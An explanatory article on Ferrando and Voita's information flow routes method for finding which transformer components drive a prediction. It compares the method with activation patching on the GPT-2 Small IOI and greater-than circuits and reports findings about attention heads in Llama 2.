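# Information flow routes: Ferrando and Voita's method for tracing how a language model reaches a prediction

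## The problem: finding the parts of a model that produce a prediction

Information flow routes are small graphs that show which parts of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, contributed most to a single prediction. Javier Ferrando of the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya, then an intern at Meta AI, and Elena Voita of Meta AI introduced them in *Information Flow Routes*, a preprint from February 2024. The paper appeared that November in the proceedings of EMNLP, a large conference on natural language processing. The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a network does in terms of its internal components.

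Most earlier work found the components important to a prediction by changing a value inside the model and measuring how the output changed. Ferrando and Voita instead calculate importance from a single ordinary run. They claim that this works for any prediction, gives more information about each one, and takes about a hundredth of the time. They also use it to identify which components of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, matter for text in general and which matter mainly for a specific domain, such as code.

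### From tokens to a prediction

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 Small, the 2019 OpenAI model that serves as the main test case below, the list has 768 entries. From then on each token position has one running vector, its residual stream, and the network changes that vector only by adding to it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe a layer as two such additions. Leaving out a normalisation step, they are:

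x′ = x + Attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x″ = x′ + FFN(x′)

The attention block consists of several parallel attention heads. GPT-2 Small has 12 in each of its 12 layers, or 144 in total. A head computes a query vector from the current position and a key vector from each position up to and including the current one. How well the query matches each key determines that position's attention weight, and the weights add up to 1. The head then multiplies the vector at each of these positions by a fixed matrix, scales the result by the attention weight, and adds the sum of the results to the residual stream at the current position. A head "attends to" the positions with large weights. Heads are the only components that move information between positions, since the feed-forward block (FFN) transforms each position separately.

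After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Since the final vector is a sum, each logit is very nearly a sum too, with one term for every head and feed-forward block that added to the vector at that position. An early head may add nothing useful to the logit directly but still supply information that a later head uses, so these terms alone don't identify every part of the model that contributed to the prediction.

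Researchers look for a circuit, a subgraph of the model that accounts for its behaviour on some task. The nodes are components such as attention heads, and the edges are the connections that carry one component's output to another.

### Activation patching on one sentence

The best-known circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). A model can solve it by collecting the names so far, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other.

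GPT-2 Small gave the indirect object a higher probability than the subject in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. The logit of the correct name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the other name, a gap that makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The experiments track this gap, called the logit difference.

Activation patching asks what a given head contributes to it, and needs three runs of the model.

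1. Run the model on the original sentence and note the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".
2. Run it on a contrast prompt with three different names, for example "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Mark gave a drink to", and store the output of every head.
3. Run the original sentence again, but replace the output of one head at one position with its stored output from the contrast prompt. All later components compute their values from the altered vector. Then measure the gap between "Mary" and "John" again.

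Suppose, as a made-up example, that the logit gap falls from 3.5 to 1.5. This would mean the head's normal output increased the gap in favor of the right answer by about two logits. If the gap stays at 3.5, the obvious interpretation is that the head does not matter for this task.

Which heads patching finds depends largely on the contrast prompt. Here, both prompts have the same grammar, and a name should come next in both. A head that only detects these shared features produces similar output on either prompt, so swapping its output changes little. But the contrast prompt has no repeated name, and therefore no single correct answer. Patching with it identifies the heads that handle the repetition and misses those that are necessary for both prompts.

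One can also patch in the opposite direction, from the original sentence into the contrast prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes the procedure above ("noising"), which finds components that are necessary for the behaviour, from the reverse ("denoising"), which finds components that are sufficient to restore it. The two methods can give different results. If either of two heads could produce the behaviour alone, restoring one brings it back, while removing one may change nothing.

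### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small

Ordinary patching lets the swapped value affect everything downstream, so it cannot distinguish a head that acts on the output directly from one that acts through other heads. Wang and colleagues used a refinement called path patching, which holds the other attention heads at their original values and lets the change through only along chosen connections. They first found the heads that directly affect the logits, then the heads that influence those, and so on back towards the input. They found a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. The labels below give layer and head, both counted from zero.

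| Class | Heads | Acts at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" |
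| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | varies from head to head |

The circuit begins at the second "John", where duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Induction heads provide the same information indirectly. Previous token heads have already copied "John" into the residual stream of the next word, "went", and the induction heads match the second "John" against that copy. Induction heads are better known for continuing repeated text (having seen A B, and then A again, they raise the score of B). In this circuit, their output indicates where the first "John" is and that the name has appeared before.

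S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it alters the query vectors of the name mover heads and lowers their attention to "John". The name movers then attend mainly to "Mary", giving the indirect object 0.59 of their attention on average, and copy whatever they attend to into the output. To check the copying, Wang and colleagues applied each name mover's matrix to names in general. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

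They also separated the effects of two kinds of information in the S-inhibition signal, the repeated name's identity and its position, by patching in outputs from sentences that changed one or the other. Position had the larger effect. Inverting both moved the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the logit for "John" was now higher than the logit for "Mary" by almost as much as it had been lower before.

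The negative name movers are odd because they lower the right answer's score. Wang and colleagues guessed that they hedge the model's predictions. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) later worked out what one of these heads, 10.7, does on ordinary text. When earlier layers already predict a token that has appeared in the context, the head attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the token's score. After "All's fair in love and", it suppresses a second "love", which makes "war" more likely. They estimate that this behavior accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect.

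Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in several ways. To measure faithfulness, they replaced the output of everything outside the circuit, except the feed-forward blocks, with its average on three-name prompts. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. But a circuit can match the model's output even when it leaves out parts of the model's mechanism. A cruder circuit, without the negative and backup heads, came closer, with a gap of only 0.1.

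The completeness test checks for this weakness by removing the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model and comparing their behavior. The two still behaved alike when the researchers removed randomly chosen sets or whole classes of heads, while the cruder circuit did clearly worse. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging sets, they found some for which circuit and model differed by as much as 3.09 logits, most of the original effect. A third test, minimality, checks whether the circuit includes unnecessary heads. Every head accounted for at least 1% of the logit difference once suitable other heads were removed.

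If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, as the circuit suggests, a second mention of "Mary" in an extra sentence should cause errors. With that sentence added, GPT-2 Small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. The circuit therefore explains much, but not all, of what the model does on this task.

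### Three reasons to avoid patching

Ferrando and Voita give three reasons for not building on this technique. The first is that someone has to write the sentence templates and contrast prompts by hand for every task. The findings can depend on which contrast prompt they pick, and the technique can't be used to study predictions that fit no template. The IOI study, which covered one narrow piece of English grammar, used 15 templates filled with names, places and objects from prepared lists.

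The second is the amount of computation. Testing each component or connection requires a separate patch and another forward pass, and the number of connections grows quickly with the size of the model.

The third is self-repair. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the behaviour to collapse. The eight backup name movers, which contribute little in an intact run, had taken over the copying, and the negative name movers were reducing the logit difference by less. A researcher who judged the name movers by the effect of removing them would have concluded that they hardly matter.

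Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, put a number on the effect. Take a head that directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. If removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3, and that 0.3 is the self-repair. In general:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct contribution

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was the cause. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ruled this out as a general explanation in *The Hydra Effect*, where they found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit.

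Some of the repair looks like a by-product. Copy suppression acts on an existing prediction, so removing the name movers leaves the negative heads with less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair on the IOI task to this. Rushing and Nanda point to the normalisation step before the unembedding, which rescales the final vector to a standard size. Removing a head tends to shrink that vector, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. They estimate that this effect accounts for up to about 30% of the repair, but treat the figure as a rough indication.

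Self-repair hides components from patching-style searches. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well different methods distinguish the eight backup name movers from the other heads of GPT-2 Small, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing heads one at a time scored 0.60, and methods that estimate the effect from gradients scored between 0.58 and 0.67. A method that compares the model before and after the name movers are removed scored 0.94. The risk is smaller for a circuit's main heads than for borderline ones. Rushing and Nanda argue that a circuit search only has to decide whether a head belongs, and that a few heads usually matter so much more than the rest that partial repair won't exclude them.

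Ferrando and Voita say that their method avoids the problem because it makes no interventions. This is right in the narrow sense that no component has been removed for others to compensate for. But a method that uses only the intact run also can't reveal that the backup heads could take over.

Components can also counteract each other when no one intervenes on the model. McGrath and colleagues found late feed-forward blocks that lower the score of the leading token in ordinary runs. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. They found that each layer partly reverses the one before it in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 but not GPT-2. In models where this happens, the next layer may remove part of what a component adds, so a component that adds a lot to the residual stream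 may not contribute much to the prediction.

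## How to extract the routes, step by step

Ferrando and Voita first run the model once on the text and store its internal values: the residual stream at every position before and after each block, the attention weights, and what each block added. The remaining steps are arithmetic on these stored values.

Ferrando and Voita treat the computation as a graph. Each token position has a node at the bottom for the token's initial vector and two nodes per layer, one for the vector after the attention block and one for the vector after the feed-forward block. Each edge represents an operation that adds something to the node above it. A node that follows a feed-forward block has two incoming edges from the node directly below, one for the block's output and one for the residual connection, which passes the existing vector on unchanged. A node that follows an attention block also has a residual connection,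 plus an edge from every position up to and including its own, since the attention heads can copy information from any of them.

The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has 14 tokens, so its full graph in GPT-2 Small has 350 nodes. The algorithm keeps a small part of this graph.

1. Start at the top node of the final position, whose vector the model converts into a prediction.
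2. Calculate the importance of every edge into that node, meaning the share of the node's vector that the edge supplied.
3. Keep the edges whose importance is above the threshold τ, along with the nodes at their lower ends.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each node just added, and continue down to the bottom of the network.

The search scores only edges into nodes it has already reached. A head may supply much of the vector at "store" in an early layer, but it won't appear in the graph unless a chain of kept edges leads down to that node.

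### Splitting up an attention block

An attention block adds a single vector at each position. To find out how much of it came from "Mary", and through which head, one has to take that vector apart. The output of head h at position i is already a sum over source positions j:

Attn_h(i) = Σ_j α_h(i, j) · f_h(x_j), where f_h(x) = x · L · W_V · W_O

Here x_j is the residual stream at position j, α_h(i, j) is the attention weight from position i to position j, L is the normalisation before the block, and W_V and W_O are the head's value and output matrices. Each term α·f(x) is the vector that one head adds from one source token. Ferrando and Voita call this vector a sub-edge. At the final "to", GPT-2 Small has 168 sub-edges in every layer, one for each pairing of its 12 heads with the 14 source tokens. The new residual stream is the sum of these sub-edges and the residual connection, plus constant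 bias terms.

Writing the block as a plain sum requires two simplifications. The first is to treat the attention weights as constants for the prediction at hand, although they depend on the residual stream through the queries and keys. The second is in layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and rescales each entry by a learned factor. Only the division is nonlinear, so the method fixes the standard deviation at its value in this run. The rest is multiplication by a matrix, L, plus a constant. Llama 2 uses a variant that doesn't subtract the mean, as Ferrando and colleagues note in their primer, and the same simplification works there.

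With both simplifications, the pieces still add up to exactly what the block produced in that run. The simplifications would matter for predicting how the output would change with a different input, because the attention weights and the standard deviation would change too.

### Scoring an edge

Suppose the vectors z₁ to z_m add up to y. The importance of each depends on how close it lies to the total:

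proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖z − y‖₁, 0)

importance(z_j, y) = proximity(z_j, y) / Σ_k proximity(z_k, y)

The L1 norm of a vector y, written ‖y‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. For example, if the incoming vectors are (4, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 1), they add up to (4, 4), whose L1 norm is 8.

| Incoming vector | Distance to (4, 4) | Proximity | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 0 + 3 = 3 | 8 − 3 = 5 | 5/8 = 0.625 |
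| (1, 2) | 3 + 2 = 5 | 8 − 5 = 3 | 3/8 = 0.375 |
| (−1, 1) | 5 + 3 = 8 | 8 − 8 = 0 | 0 |

The vector (−1, 1) changed the sum from (5, 3) to (4, 4), yet it scores zero. A vector's score rises for each entry it pushes towards that entry's final sign and falls for each entry it pushes the other way. For (−1, 1), the loss in the first entry cancels the gain in the second. If the losses exceed the gains, the formula sets the score to zero.

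A component that only removes something therefore gets an importance of 0. Suppose a feed-forward block adds (−2, −2) to a residual stream of (6, 6), removing a third of it. The result is (4, 4), and the distance between the block's output and this result is 12, so the block's importance is 0 and the residual connection's is 1. The routes could therefore leave out much of what the layers do in the models where Patrawala and colleagues found that each layer partly reverses the one before it.

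### Where the formula comes from

The formula comes from ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions), a method for finding which input words a prediction depends on. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) developed it in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, working with BERT and two related models, which they used to classify text. Earlier work had measured a source token's contribution by the length of the vector it supplied. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà gave two reasons for measuring that vector's distance to the total instead.

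A vector's length doesn't reflect its direction. The vectors that come out of an attention block tend to point in similar directions whatever the text, but the directions of the pieces that make them up vary much more, especially in early layers. Two pieces of equal length can therefore contribute very differently to the total.

They also chose the L1 norm because a few entries in these vectors are very large. Euclidean distance squares every entry, so the large ones dominate it more than they dominate the L1 norm, which doesn't square them. For example, when (10, 0) and (0, 1) add up to (10, 1), the importance of (0, 1) is 0.09 with the L1 norm but about 0.005 with Euclidean distance.

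To test the method, they deleted the words it ranked as most important and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. On BERT, with short film reviews, the average fall was 0.134 when they ranked words by vector length, 0.300 with Euclidean distance and 0.317 with the L1 norm. With five gradient-based rankings, it was between 0.199 and 0.223. Most of the improvement over vector length therefore came from using distance, and switching from Euclidean distance to the L1 norm added a little. This is decent evidence that the formula helps to rank input words in a classifier, but weaker evidence that it correctly scores a single edge inside a language model, because they did not test single edges.

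ALTI also has a second stage, which the routes leave out. It collects the scores for each layer in a matrix C and multiplies the matrices:

R = C_L · C_(L−1) · … · C_1

The entries of R estimate how much of each final vector derives from each input token, summed over all the paths between them. Ferrando and Voita use only the score between directly connected nodes, which they chose because it is simple and had worked in practice, for example in detecting hallucinations in machine translation. They also score each attention head separately and include the feed-forward blocks, whereas ALTI added up the heads before measuring distance and covered only attention blocks.

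A projection also takes direction into account, by measuring how far a vector extends along the direction of the total. *Contribution Weights*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, uses a projection-based measure, which outperformed attention-based ones at finding the tokens that matter most to meaning. A projection can be negative, so it can show when a vector works against the total, although (−1, 1) in the example above would get zero from a projection too.

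### Choosing what to keep

The user has to set the threshold τ. The importances of the edges into a node add up to 1, so at most 24 can pass with τ = 0.04, 33 with 0.03 and 99 with 0.01. Ferrando and Voita used 0.04 to draw graphs of single predictions in GPT-2 Small, 0.03 to count how often each of its heads appears, and 0.01 for Llama 2. A lower value makes sense for the larger model because its 7-billion-parameter version has 32 heads per layer, so each tends to supply a smaller share. But with the lower threshold, a head can count as active in Llama 2 with a share that would be too small in GPT-2 Small, so one should be careful about comparing the counts.

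The result can also change depending on whether one applies the threshold before or after summing over heads. Suppose three heads each carry information from "Mary" to the final "to" with an importance of 0.02. Summing first gives the edge an importance of 0.06, which passes τ = 0.04, while applying the threshold to each head first removes all three, and the edge with them. Ferrando and Voita filter first, rescale the surviving scores so that they add up to 1 again, then sum over heads. They report that the choice made no significant difference in their experiments.

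Feed-forward edges generally score higher than attention-head edges because fewer edges share the total of 1 at their node. A feed-forward block shares it only with the residual connection, while a single head's vector from one token shares it with every other head and token. A higher score is therefore weak evidence that the block matters more than a head. Ferrando and Voita suggest that one could set separate thresholds for the two kinds of edge, but they didn't try it.

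### What the graph cannot show

The only limitation Ferrando and Voita list is that they tested just three model families, GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2. The algorithm itself has other limits, which apply to any model.

Because the attention weights are treated as constants, the graph shows what a head copied and from where, but not why the head attended there. This matters for the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues found work by changing where the name mover heads attend. The graph has an edge for a name mover from "Mary" to the final "to", but no edge for the influence that made its attention weight so high. An S-inhibition head can still enter the routes, since its output is part of the residual stream at "to", but its importance then reflects how much it wrote there, not its effect on another head's attention.

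Other circuit-tracing methods have the same restriction. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies circuit tracing to an image generator, also holds the attention weights constant and calls explaining them a separate, harder problem.

The scores are also local, so a path can account for only a tiny part of the final vector even if every edge on it passes the threshold. For example, if a head in layer 9 supplies 0.05 of the vector at the final position, and a head in layer 5 supplies 0.05 of the vector that the layer 9 head copied, both edges pass τ = 0.04. Multiplying their scores, as ALTI does, gives 0.0025. *InTraVisTo* (2025), another visualisation tool for transformers, avoids this by working down from the top and dividing up the flow that reaches each node, so an edge below a minor node gets a correspondingly small amount.

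Multiplying the shares along a path describes it correctly only if each layer mixes the vectors below it in fixed proportions. Ferrando and colleagues mention recent criticism that this kind of aggregation makes simplistic assumptions. Leaving out the multiplication avoids the fixed-proportions assumption, but then the method can't estimate how much an early component contributed to the final result.

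The score also doesn't measure what favored "Mary" over "John". The search starts from the whole vector at the top and doesn't use the unembedding matrix, so asking why the model preferred "Mary" to "John" would produce the same graph as asking why it preferred "Mary" to "the". The scores have no sign, so a negative name mover head, which lowers the logit of "Mary", can appear in the routes just like a name mover head that raises it. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledged the equivalent limit for classifiers in their 2022 paper on ALTI, writing that the method could not give a separate explanation for each output class.

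*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) had already described a method that does connect the scores to a word. It scores each source token by how much the token's vector adds to the word's logit, calculated by multiplying the vector by the word's column of the unembedding matrix. Subtracting the same quantity for an alternative word gives the token's effect on the choice between the two. After "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 Small gives "has" a logit 3.1 higher than "have", and the method attributes this difference mainly to "report", the singular noun that determines the verb.

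It also brings back the multiplication across layers. In one illustration, two intermediate vectors add 10 and 4 logits to the word "time". The input word "upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, so it receives 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6 logits. The routes have neither feature.

Finally, importance does not measure cause and effect. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits, classes the routes as non-causal and evaluates them with an adapted version of the formula. If a component contributes a large share of a vector, that is a reason to suspect it matters, but confirming it requires intervening on the model.

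Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Attention as a Routing Graph*, added such a check to a similar method. Their search also works backwards from the answer after a single run, but it scores each connection by its attention weight times the length of the value vector, and keeps the top 15 at each of four steps. On the IOI task in GPT-2 Small, switching off the kept connections lowered the logit difference by an average of 5.30 over 100 prompts, compared with 0.13 for equally large random sets. The comparison favors the method, because the kept connections carry far more attention than random ones, and removing that much attention anywhere would probably hurt the prediction somewhat. Manvi and Tajreen acknowledge this but did not measure how much of the gap it explains. The result also doesn't directly validate Ferrando and Voita's routes, because the two methods score connections differently, but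 it shows that such a check needs only about a dozen runs.

### The LLM Transparency Tool

Meta released the method as interactive software. Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, including Ferrando and Voita, describe it in *LM Transparency Tool* (2024). The user picks a model and enters a sentence, and the tool draws a graph of the routes. Lines show attention edges, squares show feed-forward blocks, and circles show the residual stream after each block. The user can switch to the prediction at another position with the triangles along the top, without running the model again, and can adjust the threshold to make the graph denser or sparser.

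Clicking on a line shows which head is most responsible for that connection and how important the other heads are. The tool can display two maps for any head. The attention map shows the ordinary attention weights, which add up to 1 at each position. The contribution map shows the importances, which add up to the head's total importance at that position. If a head attends strongly to a token but copies almost nothing from it, the connection stands out on the attention map but hardly appears on the contribution map.

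The basic algorithm leaves each feed-forward block whole, but clicking on a square in the tool lists the neurons that contributed most to the block's output. Clicking on a circle applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at that point, a technique called the logit lens, and lists the words the model would favour if it stopped there. The tool can also apply the matrix to what a single block, head or neuron added, to show which words that component promotes or suppresses. In one example, the small OPT-125m model has to complete the end date of a war that began in 1732, and the feed-forward block in layer 10 promotes numbers above 32.

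Importance scores aren't tied to a particular answer, and these word lists partly make up for that. The lists let a user check whether a head in the routes promotes "Mary", though the result doesn't change the head's importance score.

Meta's *LLM Transparency Tool* supports GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, and users can add other models that work with TransformerLens, a library for reading a model's internal values. Tufanov and colleagues tested it on models with up to 30 billion parameters. The tool runs on a single machine, so it may not work with models that need several. Researchers can use its interface or build the graphs from Python. The code is public, but its licence rules out commercial use. Tufanov and colleagues suggest using the tool to look for components that amplify biases, or to check whether a model computes an arithmetic answer or recalls it.

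## What the routes showed in GPT-2 Small and Llama 2

Researchers had used patching to map two circuits in GPT-2 Small, one for IOI and one for a task about years. Ferrando and Voita first checked whether the routes contained the same attention heads as these circuits. They then applied the importance scores to Llama 2 on ordinary text, where they had no known circuit to compare with.

### Indirect object identification

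For IOI, Ferrando and Voita extracted routes separately for the original sentences and for contrast prompts with three different names. They set τ to 0.03 and recorded each head's activation frequency, the share of examples in which the head has at least one connection in the routes.

On the original sentences, the routes contained mostly heads from the known circuit. Several other heads also had frequencies near 1. These generic heads were about as active on the contrast prompts, so subtracting one set of frequencies from the other removed them. Ferrando and Voita interpret this to mean that the routes include everything that contributed to the prediction, and that subtraction leaves the heads specific to the task.

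Subtraction also removed the previous token heads, which belong to the circuit. Ferrando and Voita conclude that these heads matter for both kinds of prompt and are not specific to IOI. This is compatible with the patching result. In "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Mark gave a drink to", a previous token head still copies "Paul" to "went", but there is no second "Paul" for an induction head to match with the copy. Activation frequency measures only how often the head is active, which is the same for both kinds of prompt, so subtraction removes it. In an IOI prompt, patching replaces the copied name with a different one, which breaks the match.

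The evidence for the overlap is a figure with the known heads marked in colour. Ferrando and Voita don't report precision (the share of heads in the routes that belong to the circuit) or recall (the share of circuit heads that the routes include). They also didn't test whether the model could still do the task with only the routes intact. Activation frequency is a loose measure, because a head counts as active if it has a connection anywhere in the graph, while the circuit specifies the position at which each head acts.

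Even a precise overlap score would not show whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, studied circuits found with attribution patching, a gradient-based estimate of patching's effects. These circuits share most of their components with the manually found ones, but on IOI they recovered only about 60% of GPT-2 Small's behaviour, while circuits based on actual patching quickly passed 80%. A circuit can contain nearly all the right components and still fail because it lacks one crucial connection, often the one from the input to the first feed-forward block.

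### The greater-than task

The second circuit comes from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023). The model reads "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 32. Across 10,000 such prompts, it gave valid endings a total probability 81.7 percentage points higher than invalid ones, on average. Seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 carry the "32" to the end of the sentence, where the last four feed-forward blocks use it to raise the scores of later years. When only this circuit received the true start year, the model kept 89.5% of its performance.

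The start year in the contrast prompt ends in 01. On this prompt, a component that normally favours years above 32 favours years above 01, including wrong answers such as 15, so patching in its output makes the prediction worse.

Ferrando and Voita found that the greater-than heads were among the most important in the routes, along with many others. All the heads that mattered for the original prompts also mattered when the start year ended in 01, but the greater-than heads became less important when it ended in 00. They explain that a model still needs greater-than reasoning after 01, because 00 would not fit. They say that the 01 result contradicts the original study. They also say that the difference between 01 and 00 shows that patching is fragile, because its results depend on a template that a person chooses.

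These results don't contradict each other. Hanna and colleagues expected the heads to keep working on the 01 prompts but pass on the wrong year. Patching measures the damage this does, while activation frequency doesn't show which year a head carries.

The explanation for the 00 result is also doubtful. A start year of 1701 rules out two endings, 00 and 01, and a start year of 1700 rules out one. There is no obvious reason this difference would affect heads that only carry the start year to the end of the sentence. These heads also don't seem to depend on whether the answer should be larger. Hanna and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small wrongly uses the same circuit for "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17".

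Tokenisation may be a better explanation. GPT-2 Small's tokeniser splits 1732 into "17" and "32" but keeps 1700 as one token, because round years are common in text. Hanna and colleagues excluded all single-token years from their data. A prompt with 1700 therefore lacks the separate token for the last two digits that the greater-than heads normally attend to. Ferrando and Voita don't discuss this possibility. One could test it with years from the twentieth century, which are also single tokens. If the heads are also less active on a prompt with 1932, the drop isn't caused by the comparison becoming trivial.

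### The dispute over contrast prompts

The usual reply to the charge of fragility, which *MIB* also gives, is that a contrast prompt defines the question. If the contrast prompt for IOI replaces a name with a random one, the experiment tests how the model chooses the indirect object over a random name, not how it produces the indirect object at all. The answers to these two questions can differ without either being wrong.

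*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives an example from a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program instead of trained, that calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections supplies only the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing the connection's value with one from another prompt changes nothing, and the connection is left out of the circuit. Setting the value to zero removes the positions, so the circuit has to include the connection. Three automated search methods that used values from other prompts perfectly recovered the circuit without the connection, but did not fully recover the circuit that includes it.

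The same reasoning applies to the generic heads in the IOI routes. The routes should include heads that help the model recognise that a name comes next, while patching with three-name prompts misses them. This difference isn't an error in either method, but it makes their overlap harder to interpret. Miller and colleagues warn that comparing a method with a "ground truth" circuit can mislead if researchers found that circuit with a different kind of replacement.

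Ferrando and Voita's concern about fragility is still reasonable, because some choices in patching look more like technical details than changes to the question being tested. For example, when Miller and colleagues replaced the values on individual connections instead of the outputs of whole components, the IOI circuit's median score was well above 100%, compared with 87% in the original test. Using values from single contrast prompts instead of averages tended to lower the score.

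The choice of contrast prompt may matter less for some tasks. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared four kinds of contrast input for a circuit that detects repeated sequences in ESM-3, a protein language model. The choice affected the circuit's compactness more than its mechanism.

The 01/00 comparison is weak evidence against patching, because Ferrando and Voita compared activation frequencies in their own routes and did not repeat the patching experiment with 00. They did show directly that their own subtraction depends on the template. They need that subtraction to separate task-specific heads from generic ones, so their method avoids contrast prompts only when the user doesn't want this distinction.

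### Ordinary text in Llama 2

Ferrando and Voita also ran both tasks on OPT-125m, a Meta model with the same number of layers and heads as GPT-2 Small, and found similar routes. They support this with example graphs but don't measure the similarity.

The rest of their experiments use the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and text that doesn't follow a template. They began with 1,000 sentences from C4, a large collection of web pages. At each token, they recorded the importance of every head, summed over the tokens it copied from, and of every feed-forward block. The model has 32 layers, each with 32 heads and one feed-forward block, so this gives 1,056 numbers per token. They scored all the connections into each position without tracing back from the prediction, so these results test the importance formula more than the search.

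All the Llama 2 findings are correlational. They show which components score highly on which kinds of text, but Ferrando and Voita did not switch off any component to test how that would affect the model.

To compare tokens, Ferrando and Voita plotted the lists of scores with t-SNE, which places similar lists close together on a plane. Function words, such as prepositions and conjunctions, formed clusters by part of speech. Content words mostly fell into one large cluster, although verbs were somewhat separate from nouns. Ferrando and Voita suggest that how the model processes content words depends more on the wider context. The clusters matched the part of speech of the current token better than that of the next token.

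Ferrando and Voita judged the clusters by eye. Function words are few and very common, so the clusters could partly reflect individual words such as "the" rather than grammatical categories. The plot also separated the first token of a word from later ones, and the first digit of a number from later digits.

### Previous token and subword merging heads

Because of this separation, Ferrando and Voita looked for heads that join the pieces of a word. Earlier research had found such heads in machine translation models. Ferrando and Voita classified each head by what it copied, not by its attention weights.

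A previous token head takes more than half of its contribution from the token just before, in at least 70% of cases. A subword merging head has to meet two conditions:

- At later pieces of a word, it takes more than half of its contribution from earlier pieces of the same word, in at least 70% of cases.
- At the first piece of a word, its total importance is at most 0.005%, in at least 70% of cases.

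The head must also not qualify as a previous token head, because in a two-token word the earlier piece is also the previous token.

Llama 2 has several previous token heads, and almost all of them are by far the most important heads in their layers. The subword merging heads are in the lower part of the network and are also among the most important in their layers.

Other studies also locate this process in the early layers. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) found that attention from the second piece of a word to the first is high in the first two or three layers and then falls by up to 90%. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) examined a model's weights without running it on any text and found that attention favours tokens that are both related and nearby.

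The causal evidence comes from *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026), which applied activation patching to the same Llama 2 model. Busigin and Pinter split words that the model normally reads as one token into two pieces. They judged that the model had put a word back together if the second piece's vector near the end of the network resembled the vector for the whole word. The model did this well for "po" + "or" and poorly for "err" + "or".

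They then took the output of the attention block in layer 1 (counting from zero) at the second piece of a successful split and inserted it into the run on a failed one. Both runs had the same second piece, so the swap carried over information about the first. The swap moved the vector 53% of the way towards the successful word, the largest effect of any single component. Three heads accounted for 39%. The same swap between ordinary phrases, such as "the cat" and "a cat", had about an eighth of the effect.

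When the two words shared their first piece instead, swapping the attention output achieved only 1%, while swapping the output of the layer 1 feed-forward block achieved 53%. Attention therefore supplies information about the earlier piece, and the feed-forward block combines it with the current one. Busigin and Pinter found this pattern in twelve models from eight families. Their result supports Ferrando and Voita's finding that such heads matter, but "subword merging" is a slightly misleading name if the feed-forward block does the merging. The two studies identified heads by different criteria, so they may not have found exactly the same ones.

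The experiment also suggests that treating attention weights as constants does little harm here. Almost all the effect came from the content the heads copied, and swapping their attention patterns changed very little. The main limitation is that Busigin and Pinter used artificial splits. They excluded words that always take several tokens, because these have no single-token version to compare with.

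### The first period in a text

One cluster in the t-SNE plot consisted almost entirely of the first period in each text (823 of 826 points). At these periods, the heads and feed-forward blocks contributed almost nothing except in the first and last few layers, so the residual stream passed through most of the network nearly unchanged.

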